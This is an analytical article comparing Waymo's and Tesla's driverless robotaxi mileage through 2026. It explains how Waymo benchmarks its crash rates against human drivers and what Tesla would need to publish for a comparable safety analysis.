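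Waymo's total also includes miles driven empty between customers or to a depot to charge. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles from July to September had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the previous quarter. Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% over that time while its rides fell by 3%, and empty driving made up about six-sevenths of the added miles.

Tesla's million miles probably also include empty trips, although the company has not said so. If they include only miles with a passenger, the fair comparison is with Waymo's passenger miles. Last summer, 52% of Waymo's California miles had a rider. Applying that share to its 308 million miles gives about 160 million, or 160 times Tesla's total instead of 308. The ratio could also be higher. If a tenth of Tesla's miles came from testing, Waymo's 308 million would be about 340 times the remaining 900,000. No plausible difference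 in counting would bring Tesla close to Waymo's total.

Both companies' miles include some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, according to Hubbard, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, which is equivalent to 4,900 times per million miles. The staff normally advise the car rather than steer it, so it makes sense to count these miles as driverless. Tesla has published no comparable figure for remote assistance.

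### Current weekly mileage

Cumulative totals favor the company that started first. Waymo reached one million rider-only miles in January 2023, more than three and a half years before Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles. Tesla was much closer to Waymo in weekly mileage, which shows how much each fleet drives now.

In the six weeks before the launch, Tesla averaged about 101,000 unsupervised miles a week, and Waymo's 4 million a week was about 40 times as many. By the end of that period, Tesla was probably driving about 146,000 miles a week, close to the 148,000 that Poultney gave as its current rate, and Waymo was driving 27 times as many. By mid-October, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly total. In early December, Tesla was probably driving about 1.7 million miles a week if all its "autonomous" miles were unsupervised. In that case, Waymo was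 driving less than 2.5 times as many.

Waymo's growth has slowed, and its weekly mileage is now nearly constant. In late October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) still reported 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week. The California figures suggest a somewhat higher rate from July to September. If Waymo's mileage in its other three main areas held steady, all five together averaged about 4.3 million miles a week in those months.

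It isn't clear whether that pace has lasted. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November. An earlier freeway pause ran from the spring to the end of July. Waymo's California rides fell during that pause, but its mileage in the state still rose over the quarter, so the new pause may reduce rides more than miles.

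The ratio and the gap between the totals have also moved in opposite directions. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have reached about 360 million by December 2, when Tesla announced 10 million. The ratio of Waymo's total to Tesla's would have fallen from about 308 to about 36, while the gap would have widened from 307 million miles to about 350 million. It is therefore correct to say either that Tesla is catching up, based on the ratio, or that it is falling further behind, based on the gap. The gap will keep widening until Tesla drives as many miles each week as Waymo.

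### How soon Tesla could catch up

If Tesla's total keeps growing by 17% a week, as it did between July 22 and September 3, and Waymo keeps adding 4 million miles a week, the totals would meet after 39 weeks, in June 2027, at about 464 million miles each. After *t* weeks, Tesla would have 1.17^*t* million miles and Waymo would have 308 + 4*t* million. A lower growth rate for Tesla would delay that date by years.

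| Weekly growth of Tesla's total | Weeks after September 3, 2026 | When Tesla passes Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 39 | June 2027 |
| 10% | 67 | December 2027 |
| 5% | 139 | Spring 2029 |
| 3.6% | 198 | Mid-2030 |
| Constant 101,000 miles a week | None | Never |

The 3.6% is Waymo's average growth rate between its first million miles and its hundred-millionth, which Waymo (2025) announced that July. Waymo's future pace affects how long Tesla would take to catch up much less than Tesla's growth rate does. If Waymo doubled its driving to 8 million miles a week, Tesla would need two more weeks at 17% growth and less than three more months at 5%.

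So far Tesla has kept pace with the fastest of these projections. Growth of 17% a week from September 3 would produce 7.5 million unsupervised miles by December 2. Tesla reported 10 million miles, of which probably at least 7 million were unsupervised.

Tesla almost certainly can't stay on that path until June. In the last week before catching up, its cars would have to drive about 67 million miles. That would take about 52,000 vehicles, each driving as far per day as a Waymo car, compared with roughly 1,300 in December. If riders were aboard for half the miles and trips averaged about four miles, Tesla would need around 8 million trips a week, more than 20 times what Waymo provided in California in its record month. A service's percentage growth usually slows long before it reaches that size, as Waymo's did.

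Tesla could pass Waymo in weekly mileage much sooner. If Tesla reached 1.7 million miles a week in early December and kept growing by 20% a week, it would pass 4 million five weeks later. With the lower estimate of its unsupervised driving and growth of 15% a week, it would pass 4 million in February 2027.

Kothari correctly concludes that Tesla's early growth appears substantially faster than Waymo's, but his comparison is poor. He notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, reaching that total by 2020. Most of those miles must have had a human behind the wheel, since Waymo did not reach a million rider-only miles until 2023. A better comparison starts after each company's first million driverless miles. Waymo went from 1 million to 7.1 million between January and the end of October 2023, according to the mileage Kusano and colleagues analyzed. Tesla covered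 the same range in 11 to 13 weeks, about three times as fast.

### The argument over supervised miles

Many of Tesla's supporters think that comparing driverless miles misses the company's main strength. Tesla owners have driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), over 30 times Waymo's rider-only total. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* describes the supporters' argument that this driving keeps improving the software, that the software is close to no longer needing a supervisor, and that Tesla's driverless mileage will then quickly overtake Waymo's. Tesla already has millions of cars on the road with the same hardware as its Robotaxis, so in theory a software update could make them all driverless.

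The article also covers an exchange on X in which Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, called Waymo's system the most advanced large-scale use of AI in the physical world. Asked how it compared with Tesla's, Dean replied that Tesla had nowhere near Waymo's volume of rider-only miles, which he put at 96 million. He later added that Tesla had reported 50,000 driverless miles, all from new cars driving themselves from the end of the production line to the factory lot. Dean is not neutral, since he works for Waymo's parent company, but both of his figures count driverless miles.

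Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published a week before the Cybercab launch, calls trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one "a false summit" and argues that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in the car. According to the post, a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors can unconsciously smooth over situations it would otherwise have to face. The post doesn't name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads it as aimed at the company. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president of onboard software who wrote the post, also told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

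The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of mileage, which can help train the software or measure its safety. Suppose an owner's Tesla approaches a flooded underpass with FSD switched on, and the owner brakes. This is valuable for training because it gives the software an example of an unusual scene and a careful person's response. But it's nearly useless for measuring driverless safety, because the owner braked before anyone could find out whether the software would have stopped half a second later or driven into the water. Ten billion such miles can include many rare situations and still not be enough to determine how often the software would crash without a human supervising it.

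Tesla could narrow this gap by simulating what the car would have done if owners had not intervened. Outsiders could rely on the results only if Tesla published them and showed that the simulation was realistic. Even then, the mix of roads would differ, because owners decide where to switch the software on, while a taxi goes where its customers ask.

Waymo also uses supervised miles to prepare its cars, but it measures their performance on rider-only miles. In July, it began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board before letting it drive alone. Waymo has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

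Tesla's growth since September is some evidence for its supporters' case. Tesla had no unsupervised Robotaxi miles in the summer of 2025 and was driving perhaps a million or more a week by the end of 2026, which would have been hard without software that already worked well on most streets. The customer miles probably helped, although Tesla's testing and simulation may have too. Only the crash record of the driverless cars can establish whether the result is safe.

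The supporters' point about production is stronger. Catching Waymo within a year or two would take tens of thousands of cars, and Tesla can build its own. Waymo has to buy vehicles and fit them with its sensors, and it depends on outside money to expand. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to Hong, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. But building more cars only helps Tesla if the software can drive them without supervision, and until September 2026 its fleet was small because Tesla was holding back the expansion, not because it lacked cars.

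### A mileage lead is not a lower crash rate

Waymo's lead shows that it has far more experience running driverless cars and can do so on a large scale. It also makes Waymo's crash rate much easier to measure. Suppose both fleets had exactly one injury crash per million miles. Tesla would have had one such crash by September 3, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million miles, too wide to tell whether its cars were much safer than human drivers or more dangerous. Waymo would have had 308, and its interval would be 0.89 to 1.12. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in Waymo's June announcement that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates.

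But 300 million miles could also provide precise evidence that a fleet was dangerous. The case for Waymo's safety depends on its crash counts, not on distance alone. Waymo says it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. When Waymo had driven one million miles, the distance Tesla now claims, its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) called that total "not a meaningful measure of progress, without context" and pointed readers to the crashes that had happened along the way.

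A long driving record can also leave out dangers that the cars have only recently begun to face. Sataua reported that California regulators took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo had driven more than 300 million miles by then, but its published crash comparisons cover only surface streets because it had driven too little on freeways to measure its safety there.

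## How Waymo measured its crash rate against human drivers

The closest precedent for Tesla's announcement is Waymo's first million driverless miles, completed in January 2023. Along with the mileage total, Waymo (2023) released a paper by Victor and colleagues describing every contact its cars had with anything else over that distance. Of the 20 contacts, 18 were minor and two met the criteria for the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow. In more than half of the 20, another driver hit a stationary Waymo. Nobody reported an injury.

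That was a good record for a short distance. Later that year, Waymo's researchers calculated a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate a fleet has only a 6% chance of driving a million miles without one. But Waymo also claimed that the results were further evidence that its cars reduced deaths, and a million miles is too short a distance to establish that.

Tesla's announcement gave only a distance. Waymo's 2023 publication also gave:

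- the number of contacts, however slight
- how many were severe enough for an outside database, whose criteria Waymo had not chosen
- the number of reported injuries
- the circumstances of the contacts, including whether the Waymo was moving
- a definition of the miles it counted

Federal reports now list 18 driverless Tesla crashes through the end of August, over roughly the distance in which Waymo had 20 contacts. The comparison is skewed in Tesla's favor because Waymo counted every contact, while Tesla has to report property damage only above a set threshold. Tesla's cars may have had other light contacts that the company hasn't disclosed.

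### The matched benchmark

Human drivers rarely report light contacts, so counting those contacts can't show whether driverless cars are safer. Waymo's researchers therefore used a *matched benchmark*, the rate at which human drivers have crashes of a given severity in the same cities and on the same types of road. Kusano and colleagues used one in a December 2023 study covering 7.1 million miles. Waymo released the first version of its public data hub on September 5, 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

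The method has five steps. The numbers below are for injury crashes in Austin through June 2026, from Waymo's data hub.

1. **Choose a severity.** Waymo compares crashes with any injury, crashes with a serious injury or death, and crashes in which an airbag deployed. An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.
2. **Count the driverless crashes and miles.** Waymo takes the crashes from its federal reports, regardless of fault, and the miles from its own records. In Austin it had 11 injury crashes in 21.1 million miles, or 0.52 per million.
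3. **Build the human benchmark.** Researchers combine police crash records with state estimates of traffic in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most.
4. **Correct for unreported crashes.** By a federal estimate, police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so 68 crashes in the records stand for 100. With this correction, the Austin benchmark is 3.25 per million miles, or about 68 crashes over Waymo's distance.
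5. **Compute the difference and its interval.** Having 11 crashes instead of 68 is a reduction of 84%. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 11 runs from 5.5 to 19.7, so the reduction is probably between 71% and 92%.

An easy mistake in step 3 is to count human crashes instead of the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The second rate is comparable to a taxi fleet's. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it was.

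Nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from the fleet's small number of crashes. The human data cover billions of miles, and Waymo calculates that the interval would hardly change if the data covered trillions.

### Results from 7 million to 271 million miles

After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in about four injury crashes, or 0.6 per million miles. At the human benchmark of 2.80 per million miles, they would have been in about 20. The reduction was 80%, with a confidence interval of roughly 49% to 95%. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but four crashes were too few to measure its size well. The reduction in police-reported crashes was smaller, at 55%.

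In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

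The newest results cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's crash counts, some of which are calculated from its published rates. The table's intervals assume the human rate is exact, while Waymo's own charts use a slightly different method that also accounts for random variation in the human data.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
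|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

The overall reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed since 2023, while its uncertainty interval has narrowed from 46 percentage points to about 5. The figures for cyclists and motorcyclists are less certain because each is based on fewer than ten crashes. The count of serious crashes could also rise, since Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a crash as unknown until it has the report.

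Intersections account for nearly half of the overall reduction, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these, the other driver probably hit the Waymo, because Waymos rarely rear-end anyone. Streetsblog USA (2026) puts their rate at 91% below that of human drivers. The drivers behind may have been inattentive, or the Waymos may have braked unexpectedly. Waymo's data can't distinguish between these explanations because the company does not publish who was at fault, which it considers a legal question.

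### What "841 injuries avoided" means

In its post of September 24, 2026, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The number is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers and Waymo's 183, assuming at least one injured person per crash.

This would be the number of crashes prevented if people had otherwise driven all of Waymo's miles, but some of those miles would not have been driven without the service. If 52% of the miles had a rider aboard, as in California last summer, and those riders would otherwise have driven themselves, human drivers would have had about 532 injury crashes on those trips, and Waymo would have prevented about 350. If the riders would have taken an Uber instead, the original figure is more accurate, since Uber drivers also drive without passengers between trips.

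With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the extra driving cancelled the benefit altogether. Waymo has answered this objection by saying that it would need to increase total driving by over 80%, which understates the increase needed.

The Bay Area accounts for about 500 of the 841 prevented crashes but less than a third of the miles, and San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix. Leaving San Francisco out reduces the overall improvement from 82% to about 73%. That is still a large difference, but the exact percentage depends a good deal on whether San Francisco's benchmark is right.

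### Objections to the benchmark

The average human driver is a weak standard, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure how its cars affect traffic as it is now. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to calculate, because no one records how many miles they drive. Ride-hailing drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi, but Waymo finds no public data on their crashes and mileage that would support the full range of comparisons.

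Insurance data allow a partial test against a stricter standard. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, and the reductions were 86% and 90%. This implies that the newer cars had roughly 15 to 20% fewer claims than the average car, so differences between newer and average cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

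The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because it raises the human injury rate by almost half. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure is a national estimate that may not fit its cities, and that its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls from 82% to 74%. The benchmark would have to be almost five times too high for Waymo's cars and human drivers to be statistically indistinguishable. The comparisons of airbag deployments and serious injuries don't correct for unreported crashes, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.

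Weighting by neighborhood also raises the benchmark if Waymo drives mostly in the busier parts of a city. This is reasonable in principle, because a downtown taxi should not be compared with a car in a quiet suburb. But Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. If Waymo does more of its driving in the riskier late-night hours than other motorists do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than measured.

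Empty seats probably explain little of the 82% drop in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by the same percentage and don't depend on whether anyone is aboard.

The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo contributed to without being touched, such as one caused by a driver swerving around it. Waymo excludes them because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so the data can't show whether driverless cars cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

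### Deaths

The three crashes in the first row of the results table include any fatal ones Waymo's cars have had. At the city-driving rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer 15% of the time, so Waymo's data do not yet establish that its cars kill fewer people. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the evidence would be much stronger, since an equally safe fleet would have no fatal crashes only about 0.25% of the time.

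The expected number of serious injuries in a single city can also be too small for a reliable comparison. In June, Waymo pointed out that its cars had been in no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as that driver would still have a 30% chance of having none.

Waymo had too few fatal crashes to compare with those of human drivers, so it reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in a driver's place. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of crashes that kill people now, but it can't include fatal crashes that only software would cause, which are the kind Koopman worries about.

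### Checks by people outside Waymo

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company benefits from the results. Peer reviewers check the method but can't confirm that the company counted every crash. Waymo addresses this concern better by publishing the underlying files, including the ID number of each federal crash report, so that others can repeat the calculation.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made their own comparison and accounted for unreported crashes differently. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they removed driverless crashes that a person would probably not have reported and left the human police data unchanged.

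A review of the reports from 2021 to 2024 counted any crash in which an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the crash was coded as unlikely to be reported. The final count was 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

Such judgments are open to dispute, but a few errors would not change the conclusion. Human drivers would have had about 200 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 of Waymo's crashes.

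The results by city are less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. IIHS gives the Austin figure little weight because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. If the city's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are.

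The IIHS study covers only part of human driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, where Waymo did not operate driverless during the study. Quartz (2026) mentions a related concern among analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. These limits don't make the comparison unfair on city streets, but they are reasons not to extend it to other roads.

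IIHS also relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. If Waymo had left crashes out of its federal reports, both studies would have missed them. Insurance claims are a partial safeguard, because the people who were hit file them. They also come closer to measuring fault, since someone who files a liability claim is asserting that the Waymo was responsible. In Swiss Re's first study, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles and no bodily-injury claims. The later study found two bodily-injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. But Waymo employees worked on both Swiss Re studies, so these are not fully independent either.

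*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of driverless and human crashes that belongs to each type, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they become a smaller share of the total. The pattern it found agrees with the reductions Kusano and colleagues found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. This method could include Tesla, whose crashes are in the federal data, but it can't show how often a fleet crashes, because doubling the crashes of every type would leave the shares unchanged.

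*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million driverless miles. Those of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed significantly more often over about 750,000 miles. Counting minor crashes was therefore enough to tell a good record from a poor one at roughly the distance Tesla announced in September.

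### What Tesla would have to publish

Waymo had no matched human benchmark at one million miles either, so it would be unreasonable to fault Tesla for lacking one on September 3. But by early December, Tesla's cars had probably driven at least 7 million unsupervised miles, about as many as Waymo's had when Kusano and colleagues first compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers.

| What the analysis needs | Waymo | Tesla, early December 2026 |
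|---|---|---|
| A rule for which miles count | No human driver in the car or operating it remotely | No detailed rule |
| Miles by city | In a file updated each quarter | In weekly safety reports since October |
| Miles by neighborhood | By small map cell | Not published |
| Crashes matched to those miles | A list with severity, day, location and federal report number | Federal reports, dated only by month |
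| Miles driven by remote operators | Says it has not used remote driving | Not published |
| A human benchmark | For five metropolitan areas | Not published |

Tesla's weekly safety reports are an improvement. As recently as July, IIHS wrote that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, which made it impossible to calculate a crash rate for any other company. But the published accounts of Tesla's reports don't describe a matched list of crashes or a comparison with human drivers on the same streets.

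Tesla could publish some of the missing items with little effort. For example, it knows the date of the Dallas pothole crash, and publishing that date would show whether the first million miles included an injury. Tesla also doesn't have to build the benchmark itself. Teoh and colleagues built one for Austin from public records, and others could do the same for Dallas and Houston.

Waymo's Austin benchmark may be too high for Tesla's fleet, but checking this requires mileage by neighborhood, which only Tesla can supply. For the city as a whole, correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes gives a human rate of about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles. The upper bound for Tesla's driving through September is higher, at 2.4. If Tesla's cars kept mainly to quieter parts of the city, their record does not yet show whether they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.
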